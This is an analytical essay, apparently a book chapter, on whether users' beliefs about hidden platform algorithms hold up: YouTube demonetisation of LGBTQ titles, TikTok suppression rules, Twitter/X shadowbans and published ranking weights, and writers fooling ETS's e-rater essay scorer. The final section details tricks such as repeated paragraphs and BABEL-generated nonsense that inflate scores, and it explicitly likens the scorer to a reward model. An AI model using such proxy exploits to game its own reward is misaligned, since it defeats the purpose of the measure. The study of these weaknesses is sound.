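Luck is a very unlikely explanation for this result. If YouTube had been demonetising a random third of uploads regardless of title, the chance of all 33 passing the second time would have been 0.67³³, or about one in half a million. But by Kingsley and colleagues' account, the three uploaded the original titles before the altered ones, so a change in the software between the two rounds would have looked like an effect of the words. Alternating the uploads would have ruled this out. "Happy" and "friend" are also unusually wholesome words, so replacing "gay" with "straight" would have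 been a fairer comparison, though the testers did report that "straight" passed when they tried it alone.

The clips were also empty, so the software had little to analyze besides the title. One word would probably matter less in a real video with ten minutes of speech, and the test doesn't show how many real LGBTQ videos lost their advertising. Kingsley and colleagues described the test but did not repeat it. Still, the test is much better evidence than the gossip that prompted it, and creators were probably right that an LGBTQ word in a title could change the software's decision in 2019.

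### A classifier without a list

YouTube replied that it had no list of LGBTQ words that triggered demonetisation, which may well have been true. Sealow's own theory was that a classifier, a program trained to sort videos into categories, scored each video from 0 to 1 on how likely it was to deserve demonetisation, and that YouTube acted on any score above a threshold. He used 0.35 as an example.

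Suppose the word "gay" adds 0.2 to a video's score. A title that would otherwise score 0.1 rises to 0.3 and keeps its advertising, while one that would otherwise score 0.2 rises to 0.4 and loses it. The word would then change the outcome for some titles but not others, as it did in the test, even if nobody at YouTube had written it down. YouTube's denial was about the mechanism, so the creators could still be right that the word affects whether a video keeps its advertising.

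A classifier could learn to penalise words such as "gay" from past decisions by human reviewers. Sealow pointed out that reviewers had confirmed the demonetisation of some LGBTQ creators who talked openly about sex, and of people who posted hateful videos about them. If reviewers had demonetised 5% of all videos but 40% of those with "gay" in the title, a classifier that used only this word would put the risk for those videos at 0.4. That estimate would be accurate on average, but with a threshold of 0.35 the classifier would demonetise every such video, including the 60% that reviewers would have passed.

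The odd results in the spreadsheet also suggest a classifier. A person writing a list of forbidden words would be unlikely to include "abortion" and "Colorado" but forget "abortions" and an anti-gay slur. The testers, Sealow and Een, said they did not think YouTube or its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, was homophobic, which was a sensible conclusion about intent.

YouTube also said it compared videos from LGBTQ creators with videos from the whole site whenever it introduced a new classifier, and that its current decisions were fair. That check is useful, but it could miss the problem the creators had found. Most videos by LGBTQ creators may not have an LGBTQ word in the title, especially if the creators have learned to avoid such words. Their average rate of demonetisation could then look normal even if using one of those words made demonetisation more likely.

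### An audit of 354,884 videos

A year later, Dunna, Keith and colleagues (2022) tried to measure demonetisation from outside YouTube in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain*. They tracked 354,884 videos from almost 10,000 channels between 22 July and 9 September 2020, checking each video at least once every two hours. At the time, YouTube showed advertising only on videos that earned money for their creators, so the researchers could tell from a page's code whether a video was monetised. To catch more disputes, they included channels linked to in political or banned Reddit forums.

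Only about 0.5% of the videos lost their advertising after going public. The rate was almost the same, 0.512%, for 740 videos with LGBTQ words in their captions. YouTube restored advertising to these videos less often, in 21.2% of cases compared with 30.1% overall.

Those 740 videos are too few to be reassuring. At the normal rate, about 3.7 of them would lose their advertising. At twice that rate, about seven would, but seven or more would lose it by chance about 8% of the time even if LGBTQ videos faced no extra risk. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Four demonetised videos out of 740 would be 0.54%, and restoring any whole number of those four can't give a restoration rate of 21.2%, so the percentages can't be simple shares of these 740 videos.

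A bigger problem is that Dunna and colleagues studied a different decision from the one the three creators tested. The creators tested the software's initial decision on unlisted uploads, whereas the academics could see a video only once it was public. If the software rejected a video on upload and its owner published it anyway, it appeared in their data as one that had never carried advertising. The researchers left all 40,851 videos in that category, more than a tenth of the total, out of their analysis of demonetisation because they couldn't tell whether YouTube or the creator had turned the advertising off. A creator who saw the yellow dollar sign, changed "gay" to "happy" and published would have counted as somebody who never had a problem. The audit therefore doesn't contradict the 2019 tests.

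No word in a title led to demonetisation every time, which is evidence against a simple list of banned words, at least for decisions after publication. The highest rate was 30.3%, for titles containing "spiderman", a character who had often appeared in inappropriate videos aimed at children.

Dunna and colleagues found better support for another common belief, that YouTube treats big channels more gently. Channels with over a million subscribers lost advertising on 0.33% of their videos, compared with 0.47% for channels with fewer than 100,000. They also got advertising back about twice as often (41.2% against 19.9%) and waited about half as long. Some of this was policy, because YouTube said it prioritized reviewing high-traffic videos. Big channels may also know the rules better or appeal more often.

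Many creators also suspect that YouTube recommends demonetised videos less. In the audit, view growth for channels that had a video demonetised fell by 11.8 percentage points relative to other channels. But this estimate is based on 226 videos, and the true figure could plausibly be between 0.9 and 21.5 points. The effect appeared to be reversed for the smallest and largest channels, though that could be due to chance. A controversial video might also put off both advertisers and viewers, so demonetisation and slower growth could occur together without one causing the other.

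Videos about Islam showed one of the largest gaps in the audit. They lost their advertising at a rate of 4.23%, more than eight times the average, and got it back in 1.9% of cases. The researchers looked at some of these videos and could not see why. The lawsuits they mention came from LGBTQ, Black and conservative creators. If the gap reflects a bias, a large bias can exist without being widely believed in, and an investigator who tested only popular theories would have missed this one.

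### The lawsuit

In August 2019 eight LGBTQ creators sued YouTube and Google. According to KQED, they alleged that YouTube unfairly tagged LGBTQ videos as offensive or sexually explicit, which limited what they could earn. A trial might have produced internal documents, as the case against Google Search did, but the suit never reached one. The court first dismissed it in January 2021 but let the creators amend part of it.

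In *Court Again Rejects Lawsuit Over YouTube's Allegedly Discriminatory Content Moderation*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2022) describes a ruling from September 2022. The court called the allegations of deliberate discrimination "very thin" but found them plausible enough to state a claim under California law. It still dismissed the claim, because a US law, Section 230, protects websites from liability for decisions about what to publish. The last remaining claim, about YouTube's contract with its users, failed in July 2023 (Goldman, 2023, *Court Finally Rejects "Discrimination" Lawsuit Against YouTube*). The court never examined evidence of how the software worked, so we can infer almost nothing from the creators' defeat about whether they were right.

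Goldman objects that plaintiffs can always find inconsistencies on a site as large as YouTube, because mistakes are inevitable. This is a good objection to hand-picked examples. In a similar suit by Black and Hispanic creators, the judge considered a satirical make-up tutorial on how to look like Donald Trump and thought its jokes about white supremacy would readily explain why the algorithm had treated it differently (Tubefilter, 2023). The objection is weaker against the 100-title test, because the testers took their titles from search results before they knew which would fail, and changed only a word or two in each.

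### What TikTok's documents revealed

On TikTok, the best-known beliefs about hidden penalties concern reach rather than pay. The app's main feed, the For You page, shows each viewer videos mostly from strangers, so a creator whose videos rarely appear there has few other ways to find an audience. Karizat and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American users and described a folk theory they called the "identity strainer", in which the algorithm filters out people because of characteristics such as their race, body size, disability or sexuality. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They’ve Over-Emphasized That One Search*, note that users in that study resisted the suppression they perceived.

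Part of the theory had already turned out to be true. In March 2020 The Intercept published internal documents in which TikTok told its moderators to keep certain videos off the For You page. The rules covered videos of people with an "abnormal body shape" or "ugly facial looks" and videos filmed in run-down homes. The stated reason was that such videos would be less attractive to new users. TikTok said the rules had been an early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. It had given the same reason a few months earlier, after the German site Netzpolitik revealed that TikTok had limited the reach of disabled users.

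The belief that TikTok held people back because of their appearance or disability was therefore right about the input and the direction of its effect. The documents The Intercept published conflict with the company's explanation of its intent. They don't establish that TikTok suppressed people because of their race, and they contain instructions for human moderators, whereas the identity strainer is a theory about the algorithm. Karizat and colleagues published their study after the leaks, so some of their participants may have got the idea from the news.

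In December 2021 The New York Times reported on a document in which TikTok explained its algorithm to non-technical staff. It gave a simplified formula for a video's score:

*P*(like) × *V*(like) + *P*(comment) × *V*(comment) + *E*(playtime) × *V*(playtime) + *P*(play) × *V*(play)

Each *P* appears to be the predicted chance that a viewer will take a certain action, *E* the predicted viewing time, and each *V* the value TikTok puts on that action or viewing time. According to the document, the real formula was much more complicated but followed the same logic. The company's ultimate goal was to gain daily users by getting people to come back and spend more time in the app.

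Nothing in this formula refers to identity, but the predictions could still depend on it, because they could depend on almost anything about a video. The goal of growth is more informative. According to The Intercept's documents, the moderation rules also served that goal, since they were meant to make the app attractive to new users. A disabled creator could correctly believe that TikTok was holding her back, but she would be wrong to infer that the system's objective was to exclude disabled people, because TikTok wanted growth and was willing to exclude them to get it.

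### Rules, classifiers and viewers

Suppose a dancer who uses a wheelchair gets far fewer views than a friend who posts dances to the same songs. Moderators may be following a rule that keeps her off the feed, a classifier may be misjudging her videos, or viewers may be swiping away sooner. She can't tell which from her view count alone.

TikTok's formula helps separate these causes. Suppose it counts only viewing time and likes, giving 1 point for each predicted second of viewing and 20 points multiplied by the probability of a like. The friend's video has a predicted viewing time of 15 seconds and a 10% chance of a like, so it scores 15 + 2 = 17. Under a moderation rule, the dancer's video might also score 17 and still never reach the feed. If a classifier is at fault, it might predict 12 seconds and a 5% chance of a like for the dancer's video, which would then score 12 + 1 = 13, even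 though people who see it enjoy it as much as the friend's. The score would also be 13 if viewers were the cause, but the prediction would be accurate.

She can partly settle this with her own figures. If people who saw the video watched for 15 seconds on average, lack of interest is a less likely explanation, though those few viewers may have been her most loyal fans. If they watched for 12 seconds, lack of interest is probably at least part of the cause. But to distinguish a rule from a classifier's error, she would need a leaked document or a pattern of strange mistakes like the one in the YouTube spreadsheet.

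Viewers may also have their own folk models. Vera and Ghosh interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they did not want to see. Nine scrolled away from such videos quickly because they believed the app measured how long they stayed. The subjects they were trying to get rid of included horror, perfume and stand-up comedy. A comedian's viewing times may therefore collapse because viewers are trying to train their feeds, even if her jokes are good.

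Small differences in viewers' reactions can also turn into large differences in reach. Vera and Ghosh summarise research by Chen and Shi, who describe how TikTok scores a new video and shows it to more people if it proves popular. Suppose the app shows each video to 300 people and then to 3,000 more if at least 30 of them like it. A creator whose video got 31 likes one day and 29 the next would see her audience fall from 3,300 people to 300, a drop of more than 90%, and might well suspect a shadowban, a secret limit on who can see her posts.

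The causes can also reinforce each other. When viewers avoid videos by disabled dancers, the algorithm learns to predict that others will too, and human reviewers' decisions become training data for a classifier. But each cause needs a different remedy. A company can withdraw a rule or retrain a classifier, but if viewers are the cause, it has to decide whether to show people videos they would rather skip.

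### Which beliefs the evidence supports

| Belief | Level of claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ words in a title could cost a video its advertising | Inputs, direction | The 100-title test in 2019 | Probably right |
| YouTube had a list of banned LGBTQ words | Inputs | Erratic test results; YouTube's denial | Probably wrong |
| YouTube meant to punish LGBTQ creators | Intent | None; the testers themselves doubted it | Unproven |
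| YouTube treated big channels more gently | Direction | Dunna and colleagues; YouTube's review policy | Right, for partly unknown reasons |
| YouTube recommended demonetised videos less | Direction | Slower growth in views | Unclear |
| TikTok held people back for their appearance or disability | Inputs, direction | Moderation rules published in 2019 and 2020 | Confirmed |
| TikTok's algorithm suppresses people for their race | Inputs, direction | Users' experiences | Untested |

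None of these beliefs includes a weight, so the evidence can't show whether creators would have estimated one well. Some of the verdicts may also be out of date. According to The Independent, Sealow said it was hard to tell how often YouTube retrained its software, so a result from 2019 may not hold for its current classifier.

TikTok creators would find it much harder to run a test like the one on YouTube. YouTube showed its decision with a yellow dollar sign, but TikTok creators would have to infer a penalty from reach, which varies enormously from one video to the next. If 40% of ordinary videos got past their first audience and a penalty cut this to 30%, a creator would need about 360 videos of each kind, or two years' work at one a day, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Andrew tested about 450 titles a day because YouTube would make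 a decision on an empty two-second clip. On TikTok, the test would depend on viewers, who would swipe away from an empty clip whatever its title was.

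## Twitter and X users before and after the ranking code was published

TikTok creators have almost nothing official to check their beliefs against. Users of Twitter, which became X in July 2023, have had more official information, because the company published parts of its ranking code in 2023 and much more in 2026. Before any code was published, users already believed that Twitter secretly hid some accounts and that certain kinds of post, such as replies, images and links, gained or lost reach.

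### Two meanings of "shadowban"

In July 2018 Vice claimed that Twitter was limiting the visibility of prominent Republicans, and Donald Trump accused the company of "SHADOW BANNING" them. *Trump accuses Twitter of stifling Republicans, offers no evidence* (Chiacu, 2018) reports that the complaint covered the drop-down suggestions in Twitter's search box. Twitter denied shadowbanning anyone.

*Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018) quotes the executives Vijaya Gadde and Kayvon Beykpour denying that Twitter shadowbanned users. They defined shadowbanning as "deliberately making someone's content undiscoverable to everyone except the person who posted it", without that person's knowledge. They said users could always see tweets from accounts they followed, though they might have to go to the account's profile. They also said Twitter ranked tweets and search results.

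*Shadow banning* (Greenberg, 2018) defines the term more broadly, as any practice that limits someone's reach. Suppose the café owner's account disappears from search, but her followers still see her posts. She has been shadowbanned under Greenberg's definition but not under Twitter's, so Twitter could truthfully deny shadowbanning her even if she was right that it was hiding her.

Many users also believed that Twitter hid people because of their politics. But Beykpour, whom Nieman Lab quotes, said that since May 2018 Twitter had used machine learning to limit accounts it thought harmed public conversation, based on how they behaved and whether they interacted with accounts that broke its rules. The researcher Renée DiResta objected that Vice had no evidence that the accounts' politics, rather than their behaviour, was the cause. Her objection was fair, although a rule about behaviour could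 still affect one party more than another.

### Whether the hidden accounts looked random

Twitter had also blamed bugs for some restrictions. In *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) tested whether random bugs could explain the hidden accounts. In April 2020 they checked more than 2.5 million profiles for three restrictions. Under a *suggestion ban*, Twitter never suggests the account in searches, which is what the Republicans had complained about. Under a *search ban*, the account doesn't appear even when somebody searches for its exact name. Under a *ghost ban*, Twitter replaces the tweet with a notice that it is unavailable.

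The researchers started from four groups: random accounts, suspected troll bots, celebrities and members of the French parliament. They then added the people each account had interacted with. The share of hidden accounts was 2.34% around the random accounts, 1.97% around the bots, 0.74% around the celebrities and 0.50% around the politicians. A bug that affected accounts at random would have hidden about the same share in every group. Each group contained hundreds of thousands of profiles, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the differences.

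Hidden accounts also tended to be connected to each other. In the networks around randomly chosen accounts, 16.9% of a hidden user's contacts were hidden too, compared with 2.1% of a visible user's contacts. Le Merrer and colleagues concluded that random bugs were statistically unlikely to be the cause. A model in which bans spread between people who interact, like an epidemic, fitted the data better.

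This rules out only a bug that affects everyone equally. A faulty classifier would make similar mistakes about similar accounts, and people who talk to each other tend to be similar. The method Beykpour had described would probably also produce clustering, since it considered interactions with rule-breakers. The results count against Twitter's explanation of random bugs but fit its other public explanation quite well. They can't show whether Twitter targeted conservatives, because the researchers didn't compare political parties.

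The number of accounts that counted as shadowbanned depended heavily on the definition. The crawl found 41,071 accounts with a suggestion ban, 23,219 with a search ban and 3,681 with a ghost ban, and many accounts had more than one. A ghost ban comes closest to Gadde and Beykpour's definition. Even if every ghost ban met it, more than eleven times as many accounts in the same data would count as shadowbanned under Greenberg's definition.

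### The labels behind the restrictions

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and that December gave several journalists access to its internal records. One of them, Bari Weiss, published screenshots of a staff tool in which accounts carried labels such as "Search Blacklist", "Trends Blacklist" and "Do Not Amplify". Employees called limiting an account's reach "visibility filtering". Users who believed that Twitter could deliberately do this without telling the account's owner were therefore right. But Weiss showed only a few accounts, many of them conservative, so we can't tell from the screenshots whether Twitter labelled conservatives more often than other people who behaved similarly.

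The company has since become more open about this. In the notes to its 2023 code, X lists "coarse-grained downranking" as one of the treatments its visibility filters apply and says that one purpose of the filters is to protect revenue. In August 2026, it began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their accounts and posts. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool*, reports that the test began as the company released more of its ranking code. According to Social Media Today, X offered the tool first to a random group of accounts at least a year old. Under the 2018 definition, a label people can look up is not a shadowban, however much content it hides, because they know about it.

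The August code also shows why a popular home-made test for shadowbans is unreliable. X applies stricter visibility rules to posts from strangers. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code, counts 26 checks that X drops when the viewer follows the author. If the café owner asks a regular who follows her whether he can see her latest post, he will probably say yes, even if X is hiding it from people who don't follow her.

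### What X published and what it withheld

The second belief, about which posts gain or lose reach, is easier to compare with the code. X's ranker works much like TikTok's, multiplying the predicted chance of each action by a weight and adding up the results. The model that makes the predictions has *trained parameters*, which are numbers learned from past behaviour. X's releases have differed mainly in which of these weights and parameters they included.

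| Release | What it contained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the feed's code; a list of weights | Trained parameters, training data |
| January 2026 | The design of a new ranker based on Grok, an AI model | Weights, trained parameters, training data |
| May 2026 | More components, including advertising and content classification | The weights in use |
| August 2026 | Weights, filters and visibility rules | The live model's trained parameters; some prompts and cutoffs |

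In 2023 Twitter's ranking code gave a like a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, down from 27 in the first version of the list of weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. Robison (2023) reports in *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* that critics said people couldn't understand the code without the data, and that one called the release "completely dishonest".

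The January 2026 release contained even less about weights. As heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out, readers could tell that a block counted against a post and a reply counted in its favour, but not by how much. The following month, researchers told Engadget that the code was of little use for understanding how X worked (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

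X released the weights in August. *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link to the post and −234 for reporting it.

These figures go out of date quickly. Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, reports that the weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in early December. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number wouldn't change the order of any feed. The weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so "not interested" fell from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, concludes that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty, which is true compared with a week earlier but not compared with August.

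### Common beliefs beside the weights

The 2023 release gave people new false beliefs as well as evidence against old ones. The day after it came out, Peter Yang posted a list of "boosts", which Social Media Today reproduced: 30x for likes, 20x for retweets, 2x for images or videos and 1x for replies. The list included posts containing only a web address among the negatives. Birmingham (2023) told marketers in *'Quite embarrassing' says Musk as Twitter opens its algorithm* that likes were the most powerful multiplier and that links hurt.

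*What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's CSMaP research centre, explains that people had mistaken search settings for the main feed's ranking. In the main feed, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. A user who had suspected that replies mattered more, but gave up the idea after reading Yang's list, would have replaced a correct belief with a wrong one because of the published code.

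| Belief | Published evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Likes count most | 0.5 for a like; 13.5 for a reply in 2023 and 5 in August 2026 | Wrong about the weights |
| Getting replies helps a post | A positive weight in both lists | Right |
| Images and videos get a large boost | 0.05 for opening either in August 2026 | Not as a rule |
| X penalises links | 0.2 *in favour* of a post for opening its link | No such rule in the weights |
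| One report cancels 468 likes | −234 for a report, 0.5 for a like | Wrong |

The belief that "replies do well" could mean two things. A post gains points if it is likely to get replies, but a post that is itself a reply loses a quarter of its score under the August settings, even among the author's followers.

The figure of 468 comes from dividing the weight for a report, 234, by the weight for a like, 0.5. The arithmetic is correct, but the weights apply to predicted likes and reports, not actual ones. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post, that adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 points. A 0.01% chance of a report subtracts 0.0001 × 234 = 0.0234 points. The two nearly cancel out because a report is so much less likely than a like.

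Antipov (2026) makes a similar comparison in his headline, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. Copying a link may therefore have a weight of 20 partly because few people do it. So we can't tell even from a published weight how much X values an action.

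### Scoring two posts

Suppose the newspaper editor has a story about parking fees. She can write out the main points in the post, or give the headline and a link to her site. The table shows how each version scores for one reader with the August weights. I invented the predictions, and the table includes everything on which the two versions differ.

| Action | Weight | Chance, no link | Points | Chance, with link | Points |
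|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% | 0.030 | 3% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 2% | 0.100 | 1% | 0.050 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Open the link | 0.2 | – | 0 | 15% | 0.030 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| **Total** | | | **0.117** | | **0.082** |

The version with the link scores 30% less, although the only weight that concerns links is positive. The reader is less likely to like or reply to it, perhaps because he leaves X to read the story and doesn't come back. The two versions would score the same if the chance that he opens the link were 32.5%. The gap would be wider under the 2023 weights, because a reply counted for more. Likes, replies, reposts and reports alone would give 0.273 points without the link and 0.123 with it.

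### How a ranker can penalise links without a rule

Which version of the parking story ranks higher depends on the predictions, which come from trained parameters that X has not released for its live model. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists these parameters among the omissions. Users therefore can't work out the order of the two posts from the published weights alone.

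The model learns its predictions from what people did before. If they seldom replied to posts with links, it will predict few replies to the next one, even if nobody at X dislikes links or has written a rule against them. In January X said it had removed every hand-made feature and most of the hand-written rules, so the model now determines most of what the ranker favours. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, makes the same point about political bias, which a reader could no longer expect to find in the source code.

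Training data can affect how a ranking algorithm behaves more than its code does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* argues that two algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If X trained its published design on the habits of people who love reading long articles, the resulting algorithm might well rank the linked version of the parking story first.

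Users' tactics could strengthen the effect. If skilled editors believe in a link penalty and stop putting links in their best posts, the posts that contain links will be duller on average. The model would then learn to predict even less engagement for them.

Some evidence suggests that links do lose reach. In October 2023 Musk wrote that they got less attention because the algorithm optimised for time spent on X, and people who clicked on a link left the site. An experiment with nearly 5,000 users, summarised in Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), found that the algorithm demoted traditional news outlets. These outlets mostly post links, but the model may have learned to rank them lower for other reasons. Mick also found a rule, switched off in the public code, that would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if it got far more link clicks than usual.

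Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, was still warning musicians about "link penalties" two weeks after the August release. The warning is reasonable if it means that posts with links tend to reach fewer people, but the published weights don't support the claim that X deducts points for a link. An editor could test whether links reduce reach by posting the same text many times with and without a link. The published code can't replace this test, and outsiders can't confirm that X runs it, as Slashdot's readers noted under *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

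### What people engage with and what they want

A ranker can learn to favour anger in the same way. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested Twitter for this in February 2023, a few weeks before the first code release. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

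The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the other feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). The political tweets it chose were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Each person rated both feeds, so differences between participants can't explain these results. That makes them better evidence that ranking favours divisive posts than the Polish parties' share counts were for Facebook.

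Users who believed that anger did well on Twitter were right about the direction of the effect. The experiment alone can't show whether the ranker detected anger or only predicted the replies that angry tweets would attract. The code released in March makes prediction the more likely explanation, because its weights applied to predicted actions.

Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones they had rated. Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had chosen. Yet in Twitter's own randomised experiments, people had spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Engagement was evidently a poor proxy for what people said they wanted, at least for politics.

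The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the collected tweets that person valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but it may also have shown people more posts they already agreed with. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and people may describe their tastes in a more flattering way than their behavior would suggest. Still, anyone who inferred users' wishes from Twitter's ranking would have concluded that they wanted angrier political tweets than they said they did.

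## Writers who tried to fool an automated essay scorer

Twitter had no direct record of which tweets people wanted to see, so Milli and colleagues had to ask them. An automated essay scorer is easier to check. Its designers want it to give the grade a human reader would, so anyone who doubts a score can have a person grade the essay and compare. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an American graduate school admissions exam, used this kind of check in 2001, when it invited people to try to fool its scorer and asked them to predict the result.

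### A model of human graders

Designers of an essay scorer start with a large set of essays that human readers have graded. A program measures features of each essay, such as its length, its grammatical errors and how many rare words it contains. A regression then finds the weights that best reproduce the human grades, and the program applies those weights to new essays. Ellis Page, who developed the method in the 1960s, openly acknowledged that it relied on proxies. He wrote that a computer could not determine whether a student had chosen the right word, but it could count the words missing from a list of common ones.

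ETS has used its essay scorer, *e-rater*, since 1999, according to *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006). Some testing companies let a program grade essays alone, but the GRE began using e-rater alongside a human reader in 2008.

Developers build a reward model in much the same way, but it usually learns from comparisons instead of grades and learns its own features, while e-rater's designers chose them by hand. Students who adapt their writing to the scorer correspond to the policy.

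Suppose a fitted formula gives an essay 1 point, plus half a point for every 100 words, minus a tenth of a point for every mistake. A 300-word essay with two mistakes scores 1 + 1.5 − 0.2 = 2.3. If the student pastes in a second copy, the essay has 600 words and four mistakes, and scores 1 + 3 − 0.4 = 3.6. The weight on length was reasonable for the essays the designers fitted the formula to, because students who write more in half an hour also tend to write better, and none of those students had pasted in a second copy.

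### The 2001 challenge

For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), ETS researchers recruited professors of linguistics, students, a language-centre coordinator and ETS writing specialists. The researchers told them how e-rater generally worked and which cue words it looked for. They then asked each writer to respond to two GRE questions. For each question, the writer was to produce one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower, and explain why they expected this.

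Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer had intended, then graded every essay from 1 to 6, or 0 if it was off topic. The benchmark was the average of their grades. The researchers' summary, in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), reports 63 essays by 27 people. Nine of the essays had no prediction.

| The writer's prediction | Essays | Correct | Correct by at least one point |
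|---|---|---|---|
| e-rater will score it too high | 30 | 26 (87%) | 20 (67%) |
| e-rater will score it too low | 24 | 10 (42%) | 6 (25%) |

I calculated the last column from the reported gaps because a half-point gap means little. If one reader gave a 3 and the other a 4, no whole-number score could match their average of 3.5.

The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. A subtler version, in which the writer reworded the first sentence, changed a few key words and shuffled the rest, also worked very well. Other writers rambled, missed the point or argued badly while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. Three essays scored at least three points too high, more than half the scale.

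E-rater also agreed with human readers less often on these essays than on ordinary ones. In a companion study of ordinary essays by prospective graduate students, its score was within a point of the human grade 93% of the time. In the challenge, it was within a point about 65% of the time, while the two human readers were within a point of each other 92% of the time. A scorer can therefore look almost as reliable as a human reader on ordinary essays but be much less reliable when writers try to exploit it.

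### Why raising a score was easier than lowering it

The writers mostly knew which features raised the score, and they correctly expected that e-rater would not detect when an argument made no sense. They were much worse at predicting what it would undervalue. One likely reason is that the qualities e-rater couldn't detect usually occur together with features it could. A subtle argument tends to need complex sentences and many words on the topic, so e-rater would give it a decent score without assessing the argument. Writing a fine essay without such features is harder than writing long sentences without an argument.

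Lowering a score was also harder because it required an essay that human readers would admire, and a writer who understood e-rater perfectly could still fail to write one. The 42% is therefore weaker evidence of wrong beliefs than the 87% is of right ones.

The 87% may also overstate the writers' skill. In the companion study, e-rater gave fewer very high and very low scores than human readers did, and a scorer that stays near the middle will overrate most terrible essays, whatever tricks they contain. The researchers had also asked each writer for four essays, or 108 in total, but received far fewer, and the writers may have skipped the ones for which they had no good idea.

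The study tested whether people could work out a scorer's weaknesses from a partial description, as the Facebook employee who foresaw the angry faces did. Because the writers had documentation, it did not test folk models in the strict sense. People without a description seem to do worse. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2021 study by Hsu and colleagues in which students had inaccurate folk theories of an automatic grader. Some believed it only looked for keywords, and such theories often led them to answer badly.

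That belief may have been partly right. Orgill and colleagues also describe a 2021 grader that scored students' explanations of code with a simple regression on the words in each answer. If the students faced a grader like this, they were roughly right about its inputs. They would have been mistaken, though, to think that any answer with the right words would pass, when the regression had learned from real answers which words tended to appear in correct ones.

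### Top marks for nonsense

The best-known attack on e-rater came from Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Defenders of automated scoring used to tell him that expert writers could fool the machines but students could not. In response, he and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator in 2014, a program less intelligent than any student that turns up to three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense. They based it largely on the features that Attali and Burstein had published, and finished it in four weeks, meeting once a week.

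A typical sentence reads, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." The essay containing it got a 6, the highest score, according to Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020). Perelman submitted the essays to a website where people could pay for e-rater to score practice GRE essays. His web page *BABEL Generator* lists 38 scores: 16 sixes, 18 fives and 4 fours.

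The list also shows how much length mattered. Of the 21 essays with at least 950 words, 14 got a 6, compared with only two of the 17 shorter ones. The four shortest got the only 4s. This is close to a paired test, since every essay was equally meaningless and Perelman made the longer ones by shuffling together the paragraphs of two shorter ones. However, an essay of 1,071 words got a 0 and a notice that it was too long to score.

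Perelman hypothesized in advance that if a scorer gave high marks to gibberish, it was measuring something not essential to communication, and students could learn to get high marks the same way. The scores support the first claim well, though they come from a practice site without a human reader. They don't test the second claim because, as Perelman agrees, no student could run BABEL in an exam room.

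He also argues that e-rater favours the opposite of what guides to good English recommend. He is right about the scores, but they don't show that ETS wanted pompous prose. Perelman explains that the weights come from essays that human readers graded. Those readers presumably liked essays by students with large vocabularies, who tended to write well in other ways too. E-rater's objective was to predict the readers' grades, and long words were a proxy that worked until somebody used them without meaning anything. An outsider who knew only e-rater's scores could easily have confused the proxy with the objective, just as the newspaper editor could not tell an outrage ranker from a comment ranker.

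### Detectors and second readers

ETS had two defences against this, human readers and a growing set of *advisories*, which flag essays that e-rater can't score reliably. On its high-stakes exams, an essay that gets very different scores from e-rater and a human goes to another human, and ETS typically discards e-rater's score. After the 2001 challenge, ETS added filters for off-topic and repetitive essays, so pasting the same text again no longer works.

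BABEL essays got past those filters. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 of them and ran them through the 2014 version of e-rater. Most got a 4 or a 5, and none triggered an advisory. The 2016 version scored them lower on some tasks, but still much higher than they deserved.

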